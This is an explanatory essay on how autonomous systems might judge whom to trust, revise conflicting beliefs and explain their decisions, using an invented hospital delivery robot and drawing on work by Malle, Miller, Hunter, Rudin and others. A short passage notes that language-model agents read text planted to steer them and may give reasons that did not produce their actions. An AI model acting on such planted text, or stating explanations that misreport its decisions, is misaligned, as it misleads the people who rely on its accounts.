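# Why autonomous systems may need to model how people trust, settle conflicting beliefs and explain themselves

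## Whom to believe, which belief to give up, and how to explain a decision

An autonomous intelligent system, such as a robot or a software agent, chooses its own actions toward a goal without step-by-step instruction. A system that works among people depends on them for much of its information. Some of what they tell it is wrong, some contradicts what it has already stored, and when it acts on the result, people want to know why. Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe what others say. Logicians have worked since the 1980s on rules for changing a set of beliefs without ending in contradiction. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have separately studied explanation. Most of this research treats the three problems separately, though a system can face all of them in a single task.

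### The robot and the lift

A delivery robot in a hospital is taking medicine to a ward one floor up. The maintenance log lists the lift as out of order, but on the way a nurse tells the robot that the lift works. The robot calls the lift, waits, gives up, takes the ramp and arrives late. A doctor on the ward asks why it is late.

The case is invented, but robots already work in hospitals. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the lift manufacturer adapted a Swiss hospital so that robots could carry meals, linen, equipment and rubbish through the building more easily. *Autonomous robot dog delivers medications to children at St. Joseph's Children's Hospital* (Tampa Bay 28) describes a robot in Florida that can call a lift and carries chemotherapy and other drugs that staff cannot send through the hospital's tube system. *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity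 Without Adding Beds* (PYMNTS) describes another Florida hospital where robots carry specimens, medications and equipment. A robot with a data link to the lift's controller could do without both the log and the nurse, but it would still be told things it could not check, such as that a patient has changed beds.

The robot in the case also fits a narrower description from computer science. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) covers only agents that pursue goals over time, search for a plan, carry it out and adapt it when needed. The robot adapted its plan in this way when it took the ramp. But it had to decide whom to believe before it could make any plan.

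### Testimony and trust

Both reports about the lift are testimony, meaning something learned because another speaker said it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the term applies whenever one person tells another something, not just in courtrooms. The log entry counts because a technician wrote it.

A cautious hearer might reason from testimony to belief in steps that the same article sets out. The speaker is telling me that something is so. This speaker, or people like this one, have generally been reliable about such things. So the speaker is probably reliable now, and the thing is probably so. But if the robot applies these steps to both the technician and the nurse, it will conclude that the lift is broken and that it works. To compare the two reports, it needs some estimate of source reliability, meaning the probability that a source's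 report is true. It would also help to know when the technician wrote the entry and whether the nurse has just ridden in the lift or is only assuming that it runs. David Hume held that our confidence in testimony, and so any such estimate, rests on having observed that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that children trust people before they have any such experience. A robot on its first day in a hospital similarly has little experience of whether the reports it hears are accurate.

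Whether a robot can trust anyone depends on what "trust" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added. To rely on something is, roughly, to plan on its happening. To trust people is to rely on them to be both competent and willing, while accepting that they may fail you. The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a test for the added part, which is whether a person can feel betrayed, or at least let down, when things go wrong. Someone who merely relied on something, such as an alarm clock that broke, can only be disappointed.

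By Baier's test, the robot merely relies on the nurse, unless robots can feel betrayed. Other philosophers hold what the entry calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting people is just relying on them because the risk seems low, and a robot can do that. Critics object that such views erase the difference between trusting a person and relying on a clock, and the objection seems right about friendship. Computer scientists have still mostly settled for a thin notion of trust. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, uses "trust" to mean how likely one agent is to believe what another says.

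The thin notion of trust is enough for deciding what to believe about a lift, provided that it keeps one feature of the richer notion, which is that people have motives. A nurse who wants the robot out of a crowded corridor has a reason to send it to the lift whether or not the lift is running, and a robot that only counted how often the nurse's past reports came true might be slow to notice this. For a machine, trust can then mean relying on a speaker who might be mistaken or might mislead, as distinct from merely relying on a thing, such as a clock, that has no motives.

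Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, built a humanoid robot that makes roughly this distinction. They borrowed the task from an experiment with 90 children aged three to five. Someone hides a sticker in one of two places, and an informant points to one of them. Helpers point to the right place and trickers to the wrong one. The robot keeps a separate probabilistic model of each informant, with one variable for what the informant believes and another for where the informant points. Because these can differ, the robot can in principle tell a trick from an honest mistake. Its choices matched the children's. When the researchers gave it a less mature model, it failed to tell helpers from trickers, as the younger children had. The task is simple, and the robot gets to see where the sticker was and can mark each informant right or wrong, whereas a hospital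 robot often never learns whether what it heard was true.

### From trusting to revising

Suppose the robot decides to believe the nurse. It then has to change its existing beliefs so that they fit the new information without contradiction, which is called belief revision. A belief here can be just a sentence in the robot's memory that it bases its plans on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations from the dominant theory, known as AGM after its originators Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remainder no longer implies it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. If K is the robot's set of beliefs and p is the new sentence, a standard definition builds revision out of the other two operations:

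K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising K by p means first contracting K by the denial of p, then expanding the result by p. The robot removes "the lift is out of order" and then adds "the lift works". A further rule, minimal change, requires a revision to give up as little as possible, so the robot keeps its beliefs about the ramp and the ward.

It is harder to decide what to do with a belief like "calling the lift is a waste of time", which the robot had inferred from the log. This belief does not strictly contradict "the lift works", so a robot that checked only for consistency could keep it even though it no longer had a reason to.

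The theory also assumes that the new sentence deserves belief. Its Success postulate requires that p be among the beliefs after a revision by p, and the encyclopedia describes this as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. A robot that applied Success to every report would always believe the latest one, whoever made it.

Hunter's remedy is to let trust filter a report before revision begins. His example is a patient whose doctor diagnoses a throat infection and remarks in passing that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. There are four possible states of the world, since the patient may be ill or well and the stone real or fake. The patient trusts the doctor to tell illness from health but not real stones from fakes, and so groups the states into two cells, one for "ill" and one for "well", each containing both possibilities for the stone. The doctor's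 report picks out the state "ill, with a fake stone". The patient widens this to the whole of the "ill" cell and only then revises. The diagnosis gets through and the remark about the jewel does not. (In Hunter's worked version the patient goes on believing that the diamond is real. That takes a ranking on which states that change fewer of the patient's beliefs count as more plausible. Under the cruder two-level ranking that Hunter assumes for simplicity, the patient would end with no opinion about the stone.)

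If the patient doesn't trust a speaker to tell any states apart, all the states share a single cell and the speaker's reports never change the patient's beliefs. The method becomes ordinary revision when each state has its own cell, meaning the patient trusts the speaker to tell them all apart.

The robot's problem is harder than the patient's because the technician and the nurse give conflicting reports about the same lift. If the robot trusts both of them about it, no state of the world fits both reports, so the method gives no result. Hunter therefore adds degrees of trust by assigning each source a distance between every two states. The distance is zero if the listener does not trust the source to tell the two states apart, and it increases with that trust. When reports conflict, the most trusted one prevails. Hunter does not say how a listener should set these distances, which is most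 of the robot's difficulty.

The technician and the nurse may also both have been right. The lift may have been out of order when the technician wrote the log entry and back in service by the time the nurse spoke. In that case the robot should change its belief about the lift but trust the log as much as before.

Then the robot calls the lift, and the lift does not come. This counts against the nurse's report, but not strongly, since someone may be holding the doors on another floor. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) presents a logic that separates the question of what to trust from the question of what to believe given that trust. Sometimes no possible situation both matches the data and makes all of the trusted data trustworthy. An agent that keeps its trust unchanged then believes a contradiction, so it has to change what it trusts, much as one revises beliefs. The paper leaves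 the procedure for doing so to other work. This means the robot's choice of which beliefs to revise depends on its trust, and a revision that goes badly is a reason for it to trust someone less.

### From revising to explaining

To answer the doctor's question, the system has to give an account, which is an explanation of its own decision. It could reasonably say, "The log listed the lift as out of order, but a nurse told me it was working, so I called it. It didn't come, and I took the ramp." Almost every part of this account describes the system trusting a source or revising a belief.

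Langley and colleagues say such a system should be able to do four things. It should explain the choices it made in planning, including the alternatives it considered; report which actions it carried out; explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted; and put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. The doctor is asking mainly about how events diverged from the plan. They argue that a system needs an episodic memory to answer, one that stores the states, actions and options it considered, with its reasons for choosing among them.

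The robot's current beliefs are not enough to explain its delay. If it went back to believing the log after its wait, its beliefs on arrival would include "the lift is out of order" but might include nothing about the nurse. An explanation based on those beliefs would be that the robot took the ramp because the lift was broken. That might well be true, but it would leave out the reason for the delay, that the robot stood waiting for a lift. The doctor is asking about what the robot believed earlier, and belief revision discards beliefs the robot no longer holds.

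An account is a kind of explanation. An explanation may concern something already known, whereas an argument supports a claim still in doubt. The two are easy to confuse because both answer a why-question by giving reasons, as Hahn and Tešić (2023) point out in *Argument and Explanation*. In a classic model by the philosopher Carl Hempel, an explanation is itself an argument. For example, one explains the sun's position today by deducing it from the laws of planetary motion and the sun's position at an earlier time.

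In their example, someone finds nibbled cheese in a kitchen, and the best hypothesis is a mouse. The mouse explains the nibbled cheese, but it is not an argument that the cheese has been nibbled, since anyone can see that it has. The nibbled cheese is an argument that there is a mouse. Whether one offers an explanation or an argument depends on which of the two is in question.

The doctor on the ward knows that the medicine is late, so when the robot cites the wait for the lift, it is explaining the delay and does not need to prove it. If the robot had questioned the nurse in the corridor about the lift and the nurse had replied, "I came up in it a minute ago", the reply would have been an argument, because whether the lift worked was in doubt. An argument fails if it does not support its conclusion, whereas the robot's explanation would fail if the wait had not caused the delay, even though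 the medicine was late.

Hahn and Tešić allow that some cases are hard to classify as argument or explanation, and Gascón (2023), in *After the difference between argument and explanation*, argues that the usual criteria for separating the two have problems. People also blur the two. Hahn and Tešić cite findings that an explanation raises people's confidence in a claim, and that people will offer explanations in support of a claim when evidence is scarce. So a doctor who hears a fluent story about the lift may become convinced that the lift is broken, and perhaps that the robot chose sensibly, even though the robot has given little evidence for either.

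The right answer also depends on what the doctor wants to know. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts from the idea that explaining means asking and answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. The doctor may want to know whether the medicine would have come on time if the robot had gone straight to the ramp, or whether tomorrow's delivery will be late as well. The doctor may also reply that the nurse meant the other lift, which is new testimony that the robot has to decide whether to believe.

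### Why the question has become practical

Because of language-model agents, these tasks now arise well beyond robotics. Such an agent uses a language model, a program trained to predict text, to choose its next action, such as opening a web page, sending a message or running a command. Most of what the agent learns about its task arrives as text. Strangers wrote much of that text, and some of them intended to steer any agent that reads it. If the agent deletes a file, the user can ask why and get an answer in plain words. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met their four requirements, though they asked only that one handle "at least constrained natural language". Six years later Hahn and Tešić observed that large language models give reasons for their solutions and evidence for their claims. The reasons a model gives, however, may not be the ones that produced its action.

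A designer of the hospital robot, or of an agent that reads e-mail, therefore has to decide how much knowledge of people the machine needs in order to judge whom to trust, revise its beliefs and explain its decisions well. One school of thought holds that it needs a working model of how people come to believe things, why they sometimes mislead and what they want when they ask why. Rival views hold that sound rules of inference, or a tested record of getting things right, would be enough.

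## The view that machines should reason and explain as people do

Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, and the psychologist Bertram Malle defended a version of this view in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017). They based their advice to designers on the claim that people already have a way of explaining behaviour and will apply it to a robot whether or not it fits well.

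### De Graaf and Malle's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. People regard most autonomous intelligent systems as intentional agents, that is, as agents that act for reasons.
2. People therefore apply to these systems the concepts they use to explain human action.
3. They expect the systems to explain themselves in those concepts too.
4. When a system does so, people are more likely to form a correct picture of how it works and to trust it as far as it deserves.
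5. So autonomous intelligent systems should explain their actions in the way people do.

People see intentions in things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel asked people to describe a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers gave the shapes intentions, emotions and personalities, as the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) recounts in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite later evidence that people spontaneously explain a robot's behaviour with the same tools they use for a human's. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) extends the point to self-driving cars.

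The argument does not require robots to have minds. The doctor can say that the robot "thought the lift was working" without deciding whether it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which people treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them. On one reading of Dennett, two people who attribute the same beliefs to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks the beliefs are real. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, suggests that this may be why there are few studies of whether people think robots' minds exist.

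Thellman and de Graaf's claim that people cannot help inferring a mind in other agents, including robots, strengthens the case. If they are right, people will supply their own reasons for a robot's behaviour when it gives none. A doctor who passes the robot at the lift doors may decide that it is waiting for a passenger, or that it has broken down. Thellman and de Graaf link mistaken beliefs of this kind to people blaming robots for errors the robots did not make, misjudging what robots can do and working badly with them.

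De Graaf and Malle claim only that explanations in everyday psychological terms make people more likely to trust a system accurately. This leaves room for other ways of achieving accurate trust, such as letting people watch the robot work for a month. Some readers have taken the argument to prove more. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) says that de Graaf and Malle consider such terms necessary for accurate trust.

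### Malle's theory of behaviour explanation

The concepts that de Graaf and Malle want systems to use come from Malle's earlier research on people. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes the distinctions people draw when they explain behaviour, the main one being between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people call a behaviour intentional when the person wants an outcome, believes the behaviour will lead to it, forms an intention on that basis, has the skill to carry it out and is aware of doing so. Skill matters because luck can also bring about what someone intended. People judged that a man had intentionally made a penny land on heads only if they had enough evidence that he had learned how to do it.

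People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, without mentioning how things looked to the agent. A robot explaining itself this way might say, "I brushed the door frame because a wheel slipped."

People mostly explain intentional behaviour with a reason explanation, which cites the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent chose to act. A robot might say, "I called the lift because I wanted to reach the ward quickly and thought the lift was working." Reasons can also include valuings, which are what the agent likes, dislikes or finds worthwhile, as in "I took the ramp because more waiting seemed pointless." Miller explains that a reason explanation assumes subjectivity, meaning that it describes the situation as the agent saw it, and rationality, meaning that the action has to make sense given what the agent believed and wanted. The robot's reason for calling the lift can therefore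 be a good explanation even if the lift was broken all along.

Sometimes people go further back and explain where their reasons came from. In humans this causal history may include culture, personality or unconscious motives. In a machine it would presumably include programming and training: "I believed the nurse because my designers set me to prefer recent reports to old ones." This setting explains why the robot held the belief it acted on, although the robot did not weigh the setting when it called the lift. Miller notes that such explanations can make an agent look less rational and less in control, so a robot that attributed everything to its training might seem to have had no reasons.

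People also cite enabling factors, which explain how an intended action succeeded rather than why the agent chose it. An example is "I got the medicine upstairs because the ramp was clear."

The doctor's question about the delay calls for more than one of these kinds of explanation. The robot did not mean to be late, so people would expect a cause, such as the lift not coming. They would also expect a reason for calling the lift, which the robot did intentionally. A system that follows Malle's theory therefore has to keep track of which parts of an episode it intended.

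Malle's evidence for the link between intention and reasons is strong for human behaviour. One group of students judged how intentional 20 described behaviours were, and a second group explained the same behaviours. The first group's ratings closely predicted whether the second group would offer causes or reasons, with a correlation of 0.93. Only 10% of explanations for intentional behaviour gave the causal history of the reasons. But the study used only written descriptions of human behaviour, so applying it to robots depends on separate evidence that people explain robots' behaviour in the same way.

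Other researchers divide up everyday explanation differently. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions. Peters, in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*, describes an account on which people usually explain an action by citing public facts that count in its favour, without mentioning mental states. Everyday speech may not show whether this account or Malle's is right, because Malle allows that speakers often state a belief without labelling it as one. For example, the explanation that Anne waters her plants twice a day "because they'll grow faster" gives her belief but sounds like a fact about plants. The robot can't leave out the label when its belief was false. "I called the lift because it was working" would mislead the doctor, so the robot has to say that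 it thought the lift was working, or that a nurse had told it so.

### Starting from how people explain to each other

Miller argues more broadly that researchers in explainable artificial intelligence should build on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have found about how people explain things to each other. His survey drew on more than 250 publications from those fields. He complains that most researchers in artificial intelligence had instead relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

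Miller and colleagues had made the complaint a year earlier in *Explainable AI* (2017), whose subtitle warns of "inmates running the asylum". The inmates are the experts who best understand a decision-making model, and they are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help someone who doesn't understand it. The paper recommends that researchers build on what others have learned about explanation and test the results on people.

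Contrary to what an engineer might assume, Miller concludes that people find causes more effective than probabilities in an explanation, and that a statistical generalisation leaves them unsatisfied unless they also hear why it holds. So the robot would probably help the doctor more by saying that the nurse had just come up in the lift than by saying that nurses' reports about the lift have proved right nine times in ten. Miller also finds that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they want an explanation that picks out a few causes and takes account of what they already believe.

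A machine that explains itself as people do need not always cite beliefs and desires either. Miller gives the example of a robot planning a search-and-rescue mission. People may often ask about its goals, such as why it is taking photographs or going back to refuel. If they ask why it took one action rather than another, the answer may depend on whether its planning algorithm was minimising cost or time. An engineer looking for a fault may want the algorithm's trace rather than the robot's reasons.

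Miller claims only that human explanation is a good place to start. His thesis is easier to defend than de Graaf and Malle's because it could still be true if people turned out to want a different kind of explanation from machines. Researchers could find out whether they do by testing their explanations on people, as Miller recommends.

### Why someone might be owed reasons

The argument for giving reasons so far has been that listeners find them useful. There is also a moral argument that people affected by a decision are owed reasons they can assess and, if necessary, contest.

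Suppose the hospital robot has two deliveries and goes to another ward first, leaving a patient waiting in pain. If she hears only that a scheduling program gave her delivery a low score, she has little to dispute. If she hears, "I went to the other ward first because I believed your next dose was due at four," she can reply that it was due at two. Even if four is correct, she can object that pain should come before routine deliveries.

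Malle's research helps explain why reasons are useful for this. He points out that people usually try to change what someone does by changing that person's reasons, either by correcting a belief or by adding a desire that outweighs the existing one. People also test the reasons they hear. In his example, Anne says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants. Ben can ask since when she has cared about his plants, point out that they aren't dry, or wonder why she would water them at four in the morning. The patient can test the robot's reason in the same way against its past conduct, the medication chart and the customs of the ward. But people can also make up reasons to please others. Malle mentions a schoolboy who explains a fight in whatever way is most likely to appease his teachers. A made-up reason is worse for the patient than no reason, because she will spend her effort disputing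 something that had no effect on the decision.

The moral case has limits. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* observes that we require people to be able to explain a decision only when that decision calls for it, and proposes the same approach for artificial intelligence. On this view, the robot would rarely need to explain its choice between the lift and the ramp, but it probably would need to explain a choice to leave someone in pain.

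It also matters who owes the explanation. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing law can attribute the conduct of artificial agents to identifiable people and organisations, much as it makes employers answer for their employees. If that is right, the hospital owes the patient an explanation, which could come from the robot or from a member of staff with access to its records. So the moral case supports having true and contestable reasons available, but it does not by itself show that the machine must state them.

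### Predicting, imitating and speaking

People who say that machines should reason and explain as humans do may mean any of three things:

- Predicting: a system must be able to work out what people will believe, infer or want to know.
- Imitating: a system must itself form beliefs and reach decisions in the way people do.
- Speaking: a system must describe its decisions in the terms people use for their own, such as beliefs and goals.

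Modelling how people reason, reasoning as they do and explaining as they do are largely independent. A teacher can predict the mistakes a pupil will make in subtraction without making them. A route planner that scores and compares thousands of paths does not choose as a person would, yet it can report that it took the ramp because it had concluded that the lift was not coming.

De Graaf and Malle's conclusion is about how a system speaks, as is the demand by Langley and colleagues that a system explain itself in familiar terms. To speak accurately, the system must also keep track of some facts about its own behavior. Thellman and de Graaf say that a robot would have to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, and explain the actions by reasons and the accidents by causes. A record linking each action to the goal and beliefs behind it might be enough, however the robot arrived at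 that goal and those beliefs.

Miller's account also requires a system to predict people, because he thinks that explainers fit what they say to what they take the listener to believe. It does not require the system to imitate people. He suggests giving the system a separate model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation, which might merely approximate the process that made the decision. Predicting people also matters more than imitating them when a system judges testimony. The robot that Vinanzi and colleagues built had to estimate an informant's beliefs to tell a trick from a mistake, but it did not have to be capable of tricking people or making mistakes itself.

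*Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* comes closest to requiring that machines imitate people. It assumes that people and machines will work together more easily only if someone closes the gap between how the machines behave and what people expect from their everyday psychology. That could be done by building machines that form and keep intentions the way people think humans do, or by changing what people expect.

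Imitating people is the hardest of the three to defend. Miller remarks that everyday psychology describes how we think we think, which may differ from how we actually think. A machine built to match it might therefore copy people's theory of themselves instead of their reasoning. A machine that did copy human reasoning would presumably inherit human errors too. A hospital delivery robot, for example, should not forget which ward it is going to.

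Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni raise a more practical difficulty with predicting: most theories of how people explain behaviour are qualitative and make no numerical predictions, which leaves our understanding "broad but shallow". A designer can learn from Malle's theory that the doctor will want a reason for the call to the lift, but can't use it to work out how likely the doctor is to prefer hearing about the nurse rather than the log.

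### From what people expect to what systems should do

Some designers already use people's expectations to decide what systems should do. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), for instance, bases a model for explaining judgements about an agent's goals on Malle's framework, and notes that people expect artificial agents to use the same concepts as humans.

"Expect" can mean to think something will happen or to feel entitled to it. A commuter expects a late train in the first sense, and a hotel guest expects clean sheets in the second. The psychological evidence is about what people anticipate from robots, which alone gives designers no reason to meet those expectations. The moral case does concern what people are entitled to, but it covers only some decisions. For the rest, de Graaf and Malle rely on the claim that people understand a system better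 when it explains itself in familiar concepts. Whether such explanations have this effect may depend on the machine.

The view that machines should reason and explain as people do can fail when people credit a machine with mental states it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person distracts a robot called Pepper and moves a ball from under one cup to another. Of the viewers, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf think that robots arguably have no such beliefs about other minds. The viewers who assumed otherwise were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. To explain itself as these viewers expected, Pepper would have had to claim a suspicion it never had. Thellman and de Graaf conclude that robots need to help people correct such attributions.

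The way a system talks may also lead people to expect reasons from it. Malle gave people ambiguous behaviours, such as "Anne drove above the speed limit", along with either a cause or a reason. People judged the behaviour intentional if they read a reason and unintentional if they read a cause. If this carries over to machines, a robot that stalls in a corridor and says it "decided to wait" will persuade people that it made a decision. They will then ask for its reasons, and a designer could mistake this for an expectation they had before the robot spoke.

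A better reason to explain a machine's behaviour in terms of reasons is that this describes the machine well. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that the intention behind an action is easy to identify when an agent explicitly derives its decisions from beliefs, desires and intentions. But agents that learn by trial and error plan only implicitly, and even an agent acting at random can look purposeful by chance. Language models are a disputed case, though *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what they do. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, considers it ethically acceptable to let people attribute intentions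 to artificial agents as long as it stays obvious that the agents are artificial.

The inference therefore works for a machine like the hospital robot, which stores beliefs and goals and acts on them. People will explain its behaviour by reasons anyway, and the robot can report its actual reasons, which may differ from the ones people would guess. When people expect reasons from a machine without beliefs and goals, that is an argument for telling them they are mistaken. The expectation is not an argument for making either machine imitate human reasoning. The robot can tell the doctor in ordinary words why the medicine is late, however it worked out its route.

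## The view that sound rules or proven reliability are enough

Several views compete with the argument that machines should explain themselves as people do. Some people think a machine should believe whatever logic and probability support, regardless of how people think. Others think it is enough to prove that the machine works, or to make its design simple enough to understand. Still others object to talk of trust, because they think nobody can trust a machine the way we trust a nurse.

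### Probability and logic as the standard for belief

A machine that imitated people would inherit their errors, including errors about probability. For example, people may judge "the lift is broken and an engineer is working on it" to be more likely than "the lift is broken", although the longer claim cannot be true unless the shorter one is.

The case for the rules of probability does not depend on how anyone thinks. Suppose a delivery robot is 70% confident that the lift works and 50% confident that it doesn't. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns a euro if the lift works, and 50 cents for a ticket that returns a euro if it doesn't. It will have spent €1.20 to get back exactly €1 whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. A robot is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind exactly when its levels of confidence break the rules of probability.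 Although delivery robots don't gamble, they use time and battery power based on what they believe.

On this view, psychology can help a robot communicate with people but should not change its estimates. If the doctor tends to hear "probably" as "certainly", the robot should choose another word. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, goes further and wants research on trusted systems to include mental models from cognitive science. She gives the example of a robot running ACT-R/E, a computer model of human cognition that divides time into events and explains them as a narrative. Someone who takes probability as the standard could welcome such a model for talking to the doctor but reject it for judging whether the lift works.

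The best reply is that the rules of probability govern how beliefs fit together but barely limit which beliefs a robot starts with. A robot could follow them all while being 99% confident that nurses never make mistakes, or 99% confident that they always lie. To do better, it has to know something about nurses, such as how often they check before speaking and what they gain by sending a robot away. Bayesian models of sources build this knowledge into their probabilities. A robot that reasons well about what people tell it will therefore contain a model of people, even if it does not reason as people do.

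Applying the rules can also require more calculation than any machine can do. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a hospital can combine in more than a billion ways, and a full assignment of probabilities needs a number for each one. Designers avoid this by assuming that most facts have no bearing on one another, but the rules don't determine which of these assumptions are safe. The appeal to probability is therefore a good argument against imitating human reasoning, but not against predicting what people will say and why.

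### Tested performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs help is enough to justify prescribing them. By the same standard, it is hard to see why a diagnostic program should have to explain itself when trials show that it finds more disease than the alternatives.

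A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had plausible reasons to think that large doses of beta-carotene would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, until a trial found more lung cancer among those who took it than among those who didn't. When causes are this poorly understood, a rule that favours explainable methods may favour worse ones and so harm patients. Human experts don't clearly meet a standard of explainability either. Experienced clinicians may rely on associations they cannot state, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that shaped their judgement.

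This view sets a demanding standard for a machine's makers. On this view, regulators should approve a program for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. They should do so after trials that compare it with current practice in several hospitals, and keep checking it once it is in use. Evidence that a robot carries medicine safely would not be enough to approve it for deciding which patient waits.

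A system that is reliable at one task can be dangerous when used for another. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk than the rest. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. A defender of testing can fairly say that the network predicted who dies under the usual care, which was all its data could support, and that the mistake would lie in using it for something else. But testing it against past records would not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was accurate on those records.

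Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not anything about the patient's body. She warns that the accuracy of such a model can drop sharply when a hospital buys new equipment.

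A user also faces one case at a time. Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 test deliveries, 980 arrive on time, and all 20 late ones happen when a lift is out of order. A doctor standing beside a broken lift should expect the medicine to be late. The robot's 98% record is correct but doesn't help her, because she needs to know what sort of case this one is, which she can learn from an explanation.

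Some systems may have no useful overall reliability figure. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot's rate of true answers depends on the topic and on how the user words the question, and that its makers may change it between one conversation and the next. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly mocked, it may have improved generally, or its makers may have patched that one answer. Magnus wrote about chatbots that mostly worked without looking anything up, and some of his other doubts fit today's agents less well, but his objection to a single reliability figure still applies to them.

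Finally, a low error rate does little for a person whom a decision has harmed, such as the patient whose painkillers came late. The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* (2017) argues that working well is not enough, and that people also need explanations and some form of recourse, such as compensation, when things go wrong. For example, when software sends rescuers to different parts of a disaster area, an order can be right for the whole operation but look senseless to the rescuer who receives it. The article acknowledges that its list of what people need was educated guesswork, because nobody had yet done the experiments.

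The comparison with medicines shows that we can sensibly rely on things nobody fully understands, but not that whoever relies on them may withhold the reasons for a particular decision. A doctor can't say how lithium works, but can still say why a particular patient is getting it: she has a condition that lithium has helped in trials, and nothing in her record rules it out. If the prescription turns out to be a mistake, she can dispute those reasons. Withholding reasons is especially hard to justify when, as with the hospital robot, they are recorded in a log.

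### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification offers more than testing. It uses mathematics to show that a system cannot break a stated rule in any situation that its designers have modelled. Suppose the rule is that the hospital robot never crosses the threshold of the lift unless its sensor reports a lift car behind the doors:

always (crossing → car reported)

An engineer first models the robot as a set of states, each recording the robot's location and sensor reading, and lists the steps that can lead from one state to another. The engineer then proves that the rule holds at the start, when the robot is at its charging station and not crossing anything, and that no permitted step leads from a state where the rule holds to one where it fails. Together, these prove that the rule holds in every state the robot can reach, however long it runs, which no number of test deliveries could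 show.

A failed proof can also be useful. Suppose the robot checks its sensor and then starts to cross. The model allows the car to leave while the robot is halfway over, so the rule fails, and a checking program can print the steps that led to the failure. The designer might then make the robot lock the car in place before checking the sensor. The proof then succeeds, assuming that a locked car stays put and the sensor keeps reporting it.

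The rule concerns what the sensor reports, so if dirt on the sensor makes an empty shaft look like a lift car, the robot can drive into the shaft without breaking the rule. The Conversation's example, a guarantee that a self-driving car will never accelerate when it "knows" another car is directly ahead, has the same weakness. The rule also doesn't cover anything else the robot should do, so a robot that never left its charging station would satisfy it. Engineers can add more rules, but some of what we want from the robot, such as believing the right people, is hard to state precisely enough to prove.

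Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "hard assurances" for evidence that a system meets a specification fixed in advance. They note that such evidence helps certify systems but often means little to the people who use them. That limits how far verification can replace explanation. With a proof about the lift shaft, the hospital knows that a certain accident cannot happen if the proof's assumptions hold. But the doctor, who wants to know why something happened, can learn from the proof only that the robot did not knowingly drive into the shaft.

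### A design simple enough to read

Rudin thinks that people should be able to see why a program reached an important decision, and that explanations added afterwards can't show them. She objects to black boxes, which are programs that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. A common remedy is to build a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs and offer it as the explanation. Rudin replies that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, one could use it instead of the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and nobody can tell whether a given case is one of them.

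A second model can match a program's outputs and still misrepresent how the program produced them. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history. In the data that Rudin discusses, both are correlated with race. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that mentions race, even though the original program never used it. A defendant given that rule as the explanation would be badly misinformed about why the program rated him as it did.

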